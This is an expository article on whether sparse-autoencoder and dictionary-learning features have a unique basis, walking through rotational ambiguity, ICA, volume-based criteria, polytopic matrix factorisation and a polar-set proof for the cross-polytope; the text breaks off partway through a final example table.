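# Whether learned features have a unique basis: what volume and polytope arguments can prove

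## What would it mean for learned features to have a unique basis?

A neural network converts each input, such as a passage of text, into long lists of numbers called activations, which it passes from layer to layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain a trained network by breaking its activations into parts, called features, that a person can understand separately. One feature might track whether a text is in French, another whether it mentions a dog. Researchers can't observe features directly, so they fit a model that represents the activations as combinations of certain directions, and then interpret those directions. But many sets of directions fit the same activations equally well, so a good fit is no reason to interpret one set rather than another. Results from statistics and signal processing give conditions under which only one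 set, or basis, is admissible.

### Activations as sums of directions

Suppose that a layer has m coordinates and that researchers record its activations on n inputs. The record is a matrix X with m rows and n columns, and the standard model for it is

X = AS.

The matrix A, with m rows and d columns, is the dictionary. Each column is an atom, the direction that represents one feature. The matrix S, with d rows and n columns, holds the codes, and its j-th column lists how much of each feature goes into the j-th data point. The support of a code is the set of features with nonzero values, and a code is sparse when its support is small, at most q of the d features. A dictionary is complete when it has as many atoms as dimensions and overcomplete when it has more.

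The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks build their activations in this additive way. In the version given in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature has its own direction, and a layer represents several features at once by adding their directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. The features can be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to activations is linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that are often made together. Linear representation means that the activations equal A times the feature values. It can hold without linear accessibility, which means that an inner product with a fixed probe vector recovers each feature's value to within a small error.

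The hypothesis has apparent counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the months of the year in order around a circle, which looks like a two-dimensional feature rather than a one-dimensional one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) weakens this objection by showing that such circles can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs ordinary one-dimensional features, but it does not rule out other features that break the linear rule.

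Superposition is the further hypothesis that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them along overlapping directions, which caused some interference. Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to q² log d is enough to represent d features and read them back linearly when at most q are active at once, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A nonlinear decoder needs only about q log(d/q) dimensions.

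Garg and colleagues show that features can be read out linearly even when their atoms lie close together. The probe for "cat" has to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that represents "happy", but the directions that represent "cat" and "happy" need not be nearly perpendicular to each other. A proof that needs nearly perpendicular atoms must therefore assume them. *Representational Capacity* (2026) instead infers them from the millions of features that researchers have extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet.

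The usual tool for fitting the model to a language model's activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero, which yields the code. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary and adds a constant vector. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, usually together with a penalty on codes that are not sparse; some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons and fitted dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms. It used SAEs because individual neurons were poor units of analysis. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

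### Why researchers want one basis

If the aim is to decompose a network into parts, the parts should not depend on who does the decomposing. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical when it is unique (it has no variants), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). The proofs discussed here concern uniqueness.

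The choice of basis also matters in practice, because researchers use features to edit models, for instance by switching one off and observing what changes. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that the same edit to a concept becomes a different edit to the activations under a different basis. Anthropic used SAE features, among other tools, to investigate model behaviour in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A finding based on such features is easier to trust if a second analysis would have found the same ones, but separate training runs on the same data often do not.

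None of this presupposes that the features really exist. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. The mathematics assumes that the activations arise from unobserved variables, called latent features, and the question is whether the data would then reveal them.

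### The same data in many bases

Take any exact fit X = AS and any invertible matrix W with d rows and d columns. Since W⁻¹W is the identity,

X = AS = (AW⁻¹)(WS).

The new dictionary AW⁻¹ with the new codes WS reproduces every data point exactly as the old pair did. More data cannot rule out the new pair, because the equation holds for every column, however many there are.

For example, in two dimensions, let the atoms of A be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let W be the rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The atoms of AW⁻¹ are then (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are the original atoms rotated by about 53 degrees.

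| Data point | Code with the original atoms | Code with the rotated atoms |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
| (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (4, 3) |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (7, −1) |

For the first row, the rotated atoms give 3 × (0.6, 0.8) − 4 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1.8 + 3.2, 2.4 − 2.4) = (5, 0), with no error. Now suppose a researcher switches off the first feature in the data point (5, 5). With the original atoms, the result is (0, 5). With the rotated atoms, the code (7, −1) becomes (0, −1), and the activation becomes (0.8, −0.6), which is far from (0, 5). Both sets of atoms reconstruct the data exactly, but switching off "the first feature" has a different effect in each. The codes also differ in that two of the three original codes contain a zero, while none of the rotated codes do.

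The basis can be ambiguous in the network itself, not only in the analysis. Elhage and colleagues imagine multiplying a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) by an invertible matrix M and building M⁻¹ into the weights that follow. The new model behaves identically but has different axes. A layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry and makes its axes special, but features often still don't line up with them.

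Some choices of W are harmless. If W only reorders the coordinates, feature 7 might become feature 12, but only the numbering changes. If W only rescales them, each atom stays on its own line through the origin while its length changes and its code values change in inverse proportion. A negative factor also reverses the atom's direction, which is impossible when codes must be nonnegative, as in most SAEs. In all these cases each new feature corresponds to exactly one old feature. A general rotation makes each new feature a blend of old ones, and for this reason Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, rank it as the worst of the possible ambiguities and treat order, sign and scale as trivial. Uniqueness results therefore determine a basis only up to reordering and rescaling. Where a convention has already fixed the scale, the remaining ambiguity is a signed permutation, a map that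 reorders coordinates and flips signs.

Two dictionaries for the same data can also differ in size, in which case no invertible W relates them. Leask and colleagues give the example of data made of three colours and three shapes. In a dictionary of six atoms, one for each colour and shape, a blue square activates two features, "blue" and "square". In a dictionary of nine atoms, one for each combination, it activates only one, so a penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also lists splitting one feature into several as an ambiguity beyond order and scale. Most of the theorems avoid this problem by fixing d in advance.

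### What "identifiable" means

In statistics, a model is identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates a failure of identifiability with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is not negative. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2, whatever estimation method is used.

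Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, adapt the idea to matrix factorisation. The definition assumes that a true dictionary and true codes generated X. It also requires sets of admissible dictionaries and codes, and a criterion, which is a function that assigns a number to each admissible exact fit. The factorisation is identifiable under some condition on the true factors if, whenever the condition holds, every fit that minimises the criterion equals the true one up to reordering and rescaling. Identifiability depends on all of these choices, so the same matrix X may be identifiable under one criterion and not under another. The theorem gives no guarantee when the true codes fail the condition. In the table above, a criterion that is lower for codes with more zeros would select the original atoms over the rotated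 ones, while one based only on reconstruction error would not distinguish between them.

SAE training favors sparsity, but that alone does not prove that the learned features have a unique basis. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity. They treat whether an SAE recovers a specified latent structure as a separate question that needs its own test.

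Identifying the dictionary A does not always identify the codes S. With a complete, invertible dictionary and no noise, it does, because S = A⁻¹X. An overcomplete dictionary has no such inverse. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the plane. The point (2, 2) is twice the third atom, and it is also twice the first plus twice the second. If codes may have two nonzero entries, both representations are valid, and a researcher who knows the dictionary perfectly still cannot tell which features are active. If codes may have only one, only the first representation is valid. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a general version in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They show that for some dictionaries, given any continuous sparse encoder that uses every atom, there is another with the same reconstruction accuracy but different supports on a non-negligible share of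 inputs. Anyone who knows the codes, however, can solve X = AS for the dictionary, provided that the rows of S are linearly independent.

Nelson and colleagues also use a definition of identifiability that doesn't depend on true factors. Under this definition, an SAE is identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to a signed permutation. Researchers can test this on real models, where the true features, if any exist, are unknown.

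### Why variance leaves the rotation open

The best-known method for finding directions in data is principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses perpendicular axes in order of how much the data vary along them. It resolves the ambiguity in one special case, when the true atoms are perpendicular and the features have clearly different variances. Kanavati and colleagues use shapes to explain the limits. A cloud of points shaped like an elongated ellipse has an obvious long axis, but a circular or square cloud has the same variance in every direction, so any rotation of the axes is equally good. If the true atoms are not perpendicular, PCA cannot return them whatever the variances are.

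A linear autoencoder also fails to determine a unique basis. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, show that it learns the subspace spanned by the leading principal directions but no particular axes within it, since one can insert an invertible matrix after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder without changing the output. They also show that adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights reduces this freedom from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones, meaning rotations and reflections.

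Factor analysis, an older statistical method, models data as linear mixtures of hidden Gaussian variables and has the same rotational ambiguity. Suppose that the features are independent Gaussians with unit variance and that the mixing matrix is an orthogonal matrix U. The density of a data point x is then proportional to exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²). This equals exp(−½‖x‖²) because orthogonal matrices preserve length, so the density does not depend on U. Hyvärinen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for general mixing matrices by counting. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its variances and covariances. For 100 features, there are 5,050 distinct variances and covariances, too few to determine the 10,000 unknown entries in the mixing matrix.

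Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classical remedy. It keeps the assumption that the features are statistically independent and adds that at most one is Gaussian. A square cloud then has preferred axes, parallel to its sides, for which one coordinate carries no information about the other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the coordinates dependent, because a point at the extreme of one coordinate must have zero in the other.

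Hyvärinen and colleagues begin their proof by rescaling both the true features s and a rival set Qs to be uncorrelated with unit variance, which forces Q to be orthogonal. If the rival features are also independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. This means that QDQᵀ is diagonal at every point, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the true features' log-densities. For Gaussians, D is a multiple of the identity, so every orthogonal Q satisfies this condition. For other densities, the entries of D vary, and there is a point where they all differ. At that point D has distinct eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors are unique up to order and sign, and Q must be a signed permutation.

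Independence is a strong assumption for features of text. For example, mentions of dogs and leashes tend to occur together. The standard theorem also assumes a complete dictionary. The volume and zero-pattern arguments instead put conditions on how the codes are arranged in space.

### Hulls, polytopes and determinants

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull of finitely many points is a polytope, a bounded body with flat sides, which is a polygon in two dimensions and a polyhedron in three. Two polytopes recur in this subject, the hypercube and the cross-polytope. The hypercube is the set of codes whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. The cross-polytope has corners at distance 1 in both directions along each coordinate axis, and in three dimensions it is an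 octahedron. Conditions on codes often require their hull to fill enough of such a body, and the proofs usually convert that requirement into one about the polar set, the set of all vectors whose inner product with every point in the body is at most 1.

For a square dictionary A, |det A| is the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the atoms. For example, the atoms (2, 0) and (1, 3) span a parallelogram of area 2 × 3 − 0 × 1 = 6. When a dictionary has fewer atoms than dimensions, the box's volume is the square root of det(AᵀA). For an overcomplete dictionary, that quantity is always zero.

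Determinants multiply, so |det(AW⁻¹)| = |det A| / |det W|. Dictionaries that fit the data exactly can therefore differ in volume, which makes volume a candidate criterion for choosing between them. However, it cannot favour any basis without a limit on the codes. Every rotation has determinant 1, so the two dictionaries in the table above have the same area. Repeatedly halving all the atoms and doubling all the codes also makes the volume as small as desired without changing the fit.

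## How can maximising volume select one basis?

In the oldest applications of the volume criterion, the codes were proportions of a mixture, so by definition they could not be negative and had to add up to one.

### The smallest simplex around the data

A hyperspectral camera records how strongly each patch of ground reflects light at many wavelengths, often more than 150. A pixel can cover several square metres and mix materials such as water, soil and trees. In the notation X = AS, each column of X is a pixel, each atom is the spectrum of one pure material, and each code lists the proportions of the materials in one pixel. Every pixel therefore lies in the convex hull of the atoms, which is a simplex (a triangle for three materials, a tetrahedron for four). Neither the proportions nor the reflected light can be negative, so the task is a case of nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which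 writes data as a product of two matrices without negative entries.

Requiring the codes to be proportions does not determine the atoms. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (Vu Thanh, 2024) gives a construction that always produces another fit if the atoms are unrestricted. It moves every atom directly away from the atoms' average and compensates by moving every code towards the even mixture. With three atoms, doubling their distances from the average turns the code (1, 0, 0) into (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The fit stays exact, and the area of the triangle they form quadruples.

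Larger simplices always fit, so the natural remedy is to choose the smallest simplex that encloses the data. Geologists described this idea in 1981, and Craig brought it to hyperspectral images in the 1990s. It works if the image contains a pure pixel of every material, because those pixels sit at the corners of the true simplex. In practice it often worked without pure pixels too, and Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) proved why in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*.

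A pixel's purity is measured by the Euclidean length of its code, which is 1 for a pure pixel and 1/√d for an even mixture of all d materials. For three or more materials, the smallest simplex is the true one if, for some r above 1/√(d−1), the hull of the codes contains every mixture of purity up to r. With three materials the threshold is about 0.71, the purity of a half-and-half mixture of two. The hull must then include the half-and-half mixture of each pair and extend somewhat beyond it, but no pixel has to be pure. If no pixel exceeds the threshold, recovery is impossible. With only two materials, pure pixels are required, because the shortest segment around points on a line ends at the outermost points.

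These results concern the exact minimiser. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so practical algorithms compute approximate solutions. Lin and colleagues report that these are often good.

### Small dictionaries and large codes

The same criterion can be stated in terms of the codes. Replacing A by AW⁻¹ and S by WS divides det(AᵀA) by (det W)² and multiplies det(SSᵀ) by the same factor. The product of the two determinants is therefore the same for every exact fit with d linearly independent atoms, so the fit with the smallest det(AᵀA) also has the largest det(SSᵀ). det(SSᵀ) measures how widely the codes spread. It is the product of the eigenvalues of SSᵀ, so it is close to zero whenever the codes barely extend in some direction, however far they extend in the others.

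The equivalence no longer holds once the fit is inexact. Researchers then minimise the reconstruction error plus a volume term with weight λ, and Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026), in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, show that the two versions fail in different ways as λ grows. Penalising a dictionary with a large volume tends to destroy atoms. In the Samson image, water reflects so little light that shrinking its atom reduces the volume with almost no loss of accuracy. The estimated spectrum of water contained 24 zeros at λ = 1 and 36 at λ = 50, although water does not absorb all light at any wavelength. In another image, a whole atom collapsed to zero at λ = 50.

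Rewarding large codes keeps all the atoms but pushes the codes towards a hard clustering, in which each pixel belongs entirely to one material and every material has the same number of pixels. On simulated mixtures of five minerals and other materials whose codes did sum to one, this version recovered the spectra more accurately than the small-dictionary version. A proof about exact fits is therefore not enough to choose between the two versions when the data are noisy. The form of the limit also matters. Vu Thanh and Gillis show that fixing the sums of the rows of S, instead of its columns, can make a common material harder to identify than a rare one.

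### Codes in a known polytope

The simplex is only one possible limit. Tatli and Erdogan (2022), in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*, let the codes lie in any polytope P that the analyst specifies in advance, and choose the exact fit that solves

maximise det(SSᵀ) subject to X = AS and every column of S in P.

Their only restriction on the dictionary is that its atoms must be linearly independent, which rules out overcomplete dictionaries. Unlike independent component analysis, they do not assume that the features are statistically independent.

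The earlier example of a rotation by 53 degrees shows how the criterion works. Its data points were (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). We now add a fourth, (5, −5), and require code entries to lie between −5 and 5, which makes P a square. With the original atoms, the codes equal the data points and all lie in the square. With the rotated atoms, the codes are (3, −4), (4, 3), (7, −1) and (−1, −7), and the last two lie outside. To fit them in the square, we must multiply both features by 5/7 and both atoms by 7/5. This raises the area that the atoms span from 1 to 49/25, so the criterion ranks the rotated basis below the original.

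Without the fourth point, the criterion would not have selected one basis. The map from each code (s₁, s₂) to (s₁, s₂ − s₁) sends the first three codes to (5, −5), (0, 5) and (5, 0), which are still in the square. Its determinant is 1, so the new fit ties with the original. But the map sends the fourth code to (5, −10), which is outside the square. With all four points, only signed permutations tie with the original. The result depends both on how the codes fill the polytope and on the polytope's shape.

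Each choice of polytope expresses an assumption about how features behave together.

| Polytope | Constraint on each code | Assumption about the features |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | Every entry lies between −1 and 1 | Each feature has a limited range, and all of them can be extreme at once |
| Diamond (ℓ1 ball) | Absolute values sum to at most 1 | A large value of one feature leaves little room for the others |
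| Nonnegative cube | Every entry lies between 0 and 1 | As for the cube, but features cannot be negative |
| Nonnegative diamond | Entries are nonnegative and sum to at most 1 | As for the diamond, but features cannot be negative |

The diamond, called the cross-polytope in higher dimensions, is the usual way to represent sparsity geometrically. It bounds the sum of the entries' absolute values rather than capping the number of nonzero entries at q, so it does not force any entry to be zero. For example, a code with d entries all equal to 1/d lies on its boundary.

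Mixed polytopes constrain different features in different ways. In Tatli and Erdogan's example, features 1 and 2 can take either sign and feature 3 cannot be negative. The absolute values of features 1 and 2 sum to at most 1, and so do those of features 2 and 3. When feature 2 has an absolute value of 1, the other two must be zero, but features 1 and 3 can both have an absolute value of 1 at the same time.

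### Which polytopes qualify

Some polytopes cannot single out a basis, however well the codes fill them. Tatli and Erdogan prove that a polytope can do so exactly when the only linear maps that send its set of vertices to itself are signed permutations. For such a polytope, maximising volume recovers the true factors from any sufficiently scattered codes. Codes are sufficiently scattered when their hull contains the largest ellipsoid inside the polytope and its boundary touches that ellipsoid only where the polytope's boundary does.

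The symmetry condition is necessary. Suppose that the true codes are the vertices of P, and that a linear map G permutes the vertices without being a signed permutation. Applying G to the codes only reorders them, so they all still lie in P. Repeating G enough times returns every vertex to its starting place, so the determinant of G is 1 or −1 and the volume does not change. The dictionary AG⁻¹ with the codes GS is then a second optimal solution with blended features.

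The diamond passes the test. Its vertices all lie on the coordinate axes at distance 1 from the origin, so a map that permutes them is a signed permutation, which sends every axis to an axis without changing lengths.

The cube's vertices are the vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1, so each row of G must have an inner product of 1 or −1 with every such vector. Flipping the sign of the vector's i-th entry changes this product by twice the row's i-th entry, and the change can only be 0, 2 or −2. The row's entries are therefore 0, 1 or −1. If two or more of them were nonzero, some choice of signs would give a product of at least 2, so each row has exactly one nonzero entry. In the two-dimensional case, the square, a 90-degree rotation only swaps the two features and flips a sign.

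In the plane, counting symmetries is enough to reject other shapes. Two coordinates have only eight signed permutations, while a regular polygon with k sides has 2k symmetries. A regular hexagon has twelve and a regular octagon sixteen, so both have more than eight and fail. If the octagon has a vertex on a coordinate axis and the codes are at all its vertices, two bases tie, rotated 45 degrees from each other. For a hexagon in the same position, three bases tie. Vu Thanh uses a rotation of 120 degrees to show that a regular triangle also fails.

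This sequence approaches a disc, which is not a polytope. Every rotation maps the disc to itself, so infinitely many bases attain the maximum volume. A circular cloud of data causes the same ambiguity in principal component analysis.

Orientation matters as well as shape. A square tilted by 30 degrees fails because its mirror lines no longer lie along the axes or the diagonals between them, so reflecting across those mirror lines blends the features. An upright rectangle twice as tall as it is wide technically fails too, because a map can swap its sides while rescaling them. This is harmless because it changes only the order and scale of the features.

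A polytope can pass the test and still be the wrong choice. For example, a lopsided polygon whose only linear symmetry is the identity passes, and so does the same polygon rotated by 30 degrees. An analyst who assumes the rotated version will recover a rotated basis, just as uniquely. The data determine the basis relative to an assumed polytope, and that assumption has to come from knowledge of the features.

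Checking the condition directly means trying every reordering of the vertices. A polytope with 12 vertices has about 479 million orderings, and a cube in ten dimensions has 1,024 vertices. *On Identifiable Polytope Characterization for Polytopic Matrix Factorization* (Bozkurt and Erdogan, 2022) uses group theory to shorten this check. The linear maps that preserve a polytope form a finite group, meaning that combining or reversing them gives another map in the group. Combining signed permutations always yields another signed permutation, so it is enough to check a small set of generators, which are maps that can be combined to produce all the others. A polytope with k vertices needs at most k − 1 generators.

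Bozkurt and Erdogan find the generators by turning the polytope into a graph. They put the vertices into the columns of a matrix V and compute C = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹V. The graph has one node per vertex, and the entry of C for two vertices sets the colour of the edge between them. In the three-dimensional diamond, for example, edges between opposite vertices get one colour and all other edges get another. They prove that the reorderings of nodes that preserve all the colours correspond exactly to the linear maps that preserve the polytope. Existing software usually finds these reorderings quickly, although its worst-case running time is exponential.

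About 96% of 6,000 random polytopes in up to ten dimensions passed the test. They were built by making some features signed and others nonnegative, then imposing ℓ1 limits on random groups of features. The result suggests that an irregular mixture of constraints seldom has an unwanted symmetry, but it doesn't estimate how often real features occupy such a polytope.

### Recovery in simulations and on images

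The theorem describes the best possible solution, which an algorithm may not reach. Tatli and Erdogan adapted an existing NMF algorithm. Their version reduces the squared reconstruction error plus λ log det(AᵀA + τI), where τ is a small constant, and moves each updated code to the nearest point of the polytope. They scored the results with the signal-to-interference ratio, which is high when each recovered feature contains little of the others.

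An experiment on the mixed polytope with three features used codes that satisfied the scattering condition, multiplied them by random dictionaries with four dimensions, and added noise at several levels. On average over 100 runs, the algorithm converged to solutions close to the true features, as the theorem predicts.

The researchers ran a second set of simulations on the cube, the diamond and their nonnegative versions, with ten features in 20 dimensions and 300 runs per setting. They left the scattering condition to chance, drawing random codes from an enlarged copy of the largest ellipsoid inside each polytope and moving any that fell outside the polytope to its nearest point. For the cube with 500 samples, recovery improved as the ellipsoid grew. With the ellipsoid fixed at 85% of the size needed to reach the cube's corners, recovery improved with the number of samples for all four polytopes.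 The method therefore does not need samples at the corners, which earlier proofs for the cube and the diamond had required. However, the researchers tuned λ for each polytope and sample size to improve a score that can only be computed from the true features, so an analyst of real data could not tune λ in this way.

The third experiment used real data: 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. With the diamond as the polytope and 144 atoms, as many as there are pixels, the algorithm learned atoms that look like short edges at various positions and angles. They resemble the atoms that Olshausen and Field obtained from natural images by sparse coding, a method with a different objective. The agreement is encouraging, but it cannot confirm that either method recovered the true features, because those are unknown for photographs.

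### Constraining the dictionary as well

Vu Thanh studies a variant that needs no volume criterion but requires the codes to lie in one known polytope and the rows of the dictionary to lie in another. Such limits are natural for some data, such as film ratings between one and five stars or pixel brightness between 0 and 1. If the codes and the rows are both spread widely enough in their polytopes, neither can grow in volume without leaving its polytope. Any W that shrinks one enlarges the other, so |det W| must equal 1, and every admissible exact fit has the same volume.

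The symmetry condition must still exclude the remaining maps, but only one of the two polytopes needs to satisfy it, provided that the matching factor meets the full scattering condition. However, the dictionary must now be scattered too, which Vu Thanh notes is often unrealistic for NMF. Codes tend to contain many zeros, which helps them spread to the edges of the permitted region, whereas the atoms in hyperspectral images and recommender systems are usually dense. A volume criterion remains useful for such data because it requires only the codes to be scattered.

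## Why do the proofs go through polar sets?

To show that the true basis has the largest volume, a proof must compare it with every other basis that keeps the codes inside the assumed polytope. This requires a limit on the possible bases, but the assumptions only describe where the codes lie. A basis keeps the codes in the polytope exactly when certain vectors built from it have inner products of at most 1 with every code. The polar set of the codes is the set of all vectors that meet this condition, so assumptions about the codes also limit the possible bases.

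### Polar sets

The polar set of C, written C°, consists of all vectors y such that y·x ≤ 1 for every x in C. Points of C far from the origin restrict y more than points near it. In the plane, for example, the point (2, 0) limits the first coordinate of y to at most 1/2, while the point (1/2, 0) limits it to at most 2.

Polarity reverses inclusion. If C lies inside D, every vector y in D° satisfies y·x ≤ 1 for all x in D, and hence for all x in C, so D° lies inside C°. For example, the largest value of y·x over a ball of radius r around the origin is r‖y‖, so the polar of that ball is the ball of radius 1/r around the origin.

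Polarity also exchanges the cube and the diamond. Over the cube, y·x is largest when each entry of x is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as the matching entry of y. The maximum is |y₁| + … + |y_d|, so the cube's polar is the set of y for which this sum is at most 1, which is the diamond. Over the diamond, y·x is largest at a corner, where it equals the largest |yᵢ|, so the diamond's polar is the set of y for which every |yᵢ| is at most 1, which is the cube. In general, when the origin lies inside a polytope, each facet (flat side) corresponds to one corner of the polar, and taking the polar twice gives back the original polytope.

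### The largest ellipsoid in a polytope

The scattering condition measures the spread of the codes against the inscribed ellipsoid, the largest-volume ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope. Every polytope with an interior has exactly one. A theorem of Fritz John shows how to recognise it when it is a ball. The unit ball is the largest ellipsoid in a convex body that contains it exactly when the body's boundary touches the ball at some unit vectors u₁, …, u_k, and there are positive weights c₁, …, c_k with

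Σ cᵢuᵢ = 0 and Σ cᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ = I.

These equations mean that the contact points surround the ball evenly. *Ellipsoids of maximal volume in convex bodies* proves that the equations are sufficient for the ball to have the largest volume of any ellipsoid in the body. Each contact point limits how far another ellipsoid inside the body can extend in that direction. The weighted sum of these limits bounds the sum of the ellipsoid's semi-axes by d, so their average is at most 1. Their product is then at most 1, so the ellipsoid's volume is at most the ball's.

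The cube touches the unit ball at the centres of its facets, which lie at distance 1 along each axis in both directions. Weights of 1/2 at these points satisfy John's equations. The diamond's largest ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1/√d, which touches each facet at its centre, a point of the form (±1/d, …, ±1/d). The diamond's corners are at distance 1, so this ball reaches 71% of the way to the corners in two dimensions but only 10% in 100 dimensions. Other bodies can extend further beyond their ellipsoids, but *Banach-Mazur distance and related methods of comparing convex bodies* (2026) recounts that every convex body contains an ellipsoid that covers the whole body when magnified d times.

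### Sufficiently scattered codes

Let K be the convex hull of the true codes. For the diamond, Tatli and Erdogan's definition of sufficiently scattered codes has two parts:

1. K lies inside the diamond and contains the ball of radius 1/√d.
2. K° meets the sphere of radius √d only at the corners of the cube.

The corners of the cube are the sign vectors, whose entries are all 1 or −1, so each has length √d. Taking polars of the sets in the first part shows that K° contains the cube and lies inside the ball of radius √d. K° therefore always reaches the sphere at the cube's corners, and by the second part, it reaches the sphere nowhere else. In terms of the codes, the boundary of K may touch the small ball only at the centres of the diamond's facets. Vu Thanh describes this contact condition as a way to stop the hull from enclosing the ellipsoid too tightly.

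The ball touches all 2^d facets of the diamond, and K cannot extend beyond any of them. For K to contain the ball, each facet must therefore hold enough codes to surround its centre, which takes at least d codes. A code with q nonzero entries lies on at most 2^(d−q) facets, so if every code has q nonzero entries, there must be at least d × 2^q codes. For ten features, this is 20 codes when q = 1 and 10,240 when q = 10. With many features, the scattering condition therefore requires an impractical number of codes unless most entries are zero.

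### The proof for the diamond

Any other exact fit with d atoms has the dictionary AH⁻¹ and the codes HS, for some invertible matrix H. Replacing S with HS multiplies det(SSᵀ) by (det H)², so the aim is to show that |det H| is at most 1, with equality only when H is a signed permutation. Tatli and Erdogan's proof starts from the requirement that the new codes stay in the diamond.

For a true code s, this means that the absolute values of the entries of Hs sum to at most 1. That sum is the largest value of u·(Hs) over all sign vectors u, and u·(Hs) = (Hᵀu)·s. So for every sign vector u and every code s,

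(Hᵀu)·s ≤ 1.

If the inequality holds for all the codes, it also holds for their weighted averages, which make up K. Every vector Hᵀu therefore lies in K°. The proof needs polar sets here to turn a limit on the codes into a limit on H.

By the first part of the scattering condition, K° lies inside the ball of radius √d, so ‖Hᵀu‖² ≤ d for every sign vector u. Now average over all 2^d sign vectors. Written out, ‖Hᵀu‖² is the sum of (HHᵀ)ᵢₖuᵢuₖ over all i and k. When i and k differ, uᵢuₖ is 1 for half of the sign vectors and −1 for the other half, so those terms average to zero. When i = k, uᵢuₖ is always 1. What remains is the sum of the diagonal entries of HHᵀ, which equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of H. This is the squared Frobenius norm, ‖H‖²_F, so

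‖H‖²_F ≤ d.

Let σ₁, …, σ_d be the singular values of H, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. Their squares add up to ‖H‖²_F, and their product is |det H|. The geometric mean of nonnegative numbers is never more than their arithmetic mean, so

(det H)² = σ₁² × … × σ_d² ≤ (‖H‖²_F / d)^d ≤ 1.

Equality holds only if every singular value of H is 1, which makes H orthogonal. The true basis corresponds to H = I, which has determinant 1, so no basis has a larger volume, and only an orthogonal H can give the same volume.

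The contact condition implies that any orthogonal matrix H that ties is a signed permutation. For every sign vector u, Hᵀu lies in K°, and it has length √d because H preserves length. By the contact condition, Hᵀu must also be a sign vector. For any column h of H, we can choose u so that its signs match those of h. The corresponding entry of Hᵀu is then the sum of the absolute values of h's entries, so this sum must be 1. The squares of the entries also sum to 1, because H is orthogonal. Both sums can equal 1 only if h has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Different columns are perpendicular, so their nonzero entries are in different rows, and H is a signed permutation.

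The averaging step works because of John's theorem. Up to scale, the sign vectors are the points where the ball touches the diamond, and they satisfy John's equations with equal weights. The proof uses the linear independence of the atoms only at the start, to show that every exact fit has the form (AH⁻¹)(HS).

### Eight codes in a diamond

A two-dimensional example shows what each part of the condition does. The true codes are the eight points (±t, ±(1−t)) and (±(1−t), ±t), where t is a number between 1/2 and 1. They all lie on the boundary of the diamond, and their hull K is an octagon.

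Suppose an analyst rotates the basis by 45 degrees. The code (t, 1−t) becomes ((2t−1)/√2, 1/√2). The absolute values of its entries sum to √2·t, as do those of the other seven rotated codes. The analyst then multiplies the codes by 1/(√2·t) to bring them back to the diamond's boundary, so the combined change has determinant 1/(2t²).

The polar K° is also an octagon. Four of its corners are the sign vectors (±1, ±1), and the other four lie on the axes at distance 1/t from the origin. The scattering condition depends on how this distance compares with √2, or about 1.41.

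| t | Distance of the axis corners of K° | Determinant of the turned basis | Code (t, 1−t) in the turned basis | Basis with the larger volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.78 | (0.375, 0.625) | True |
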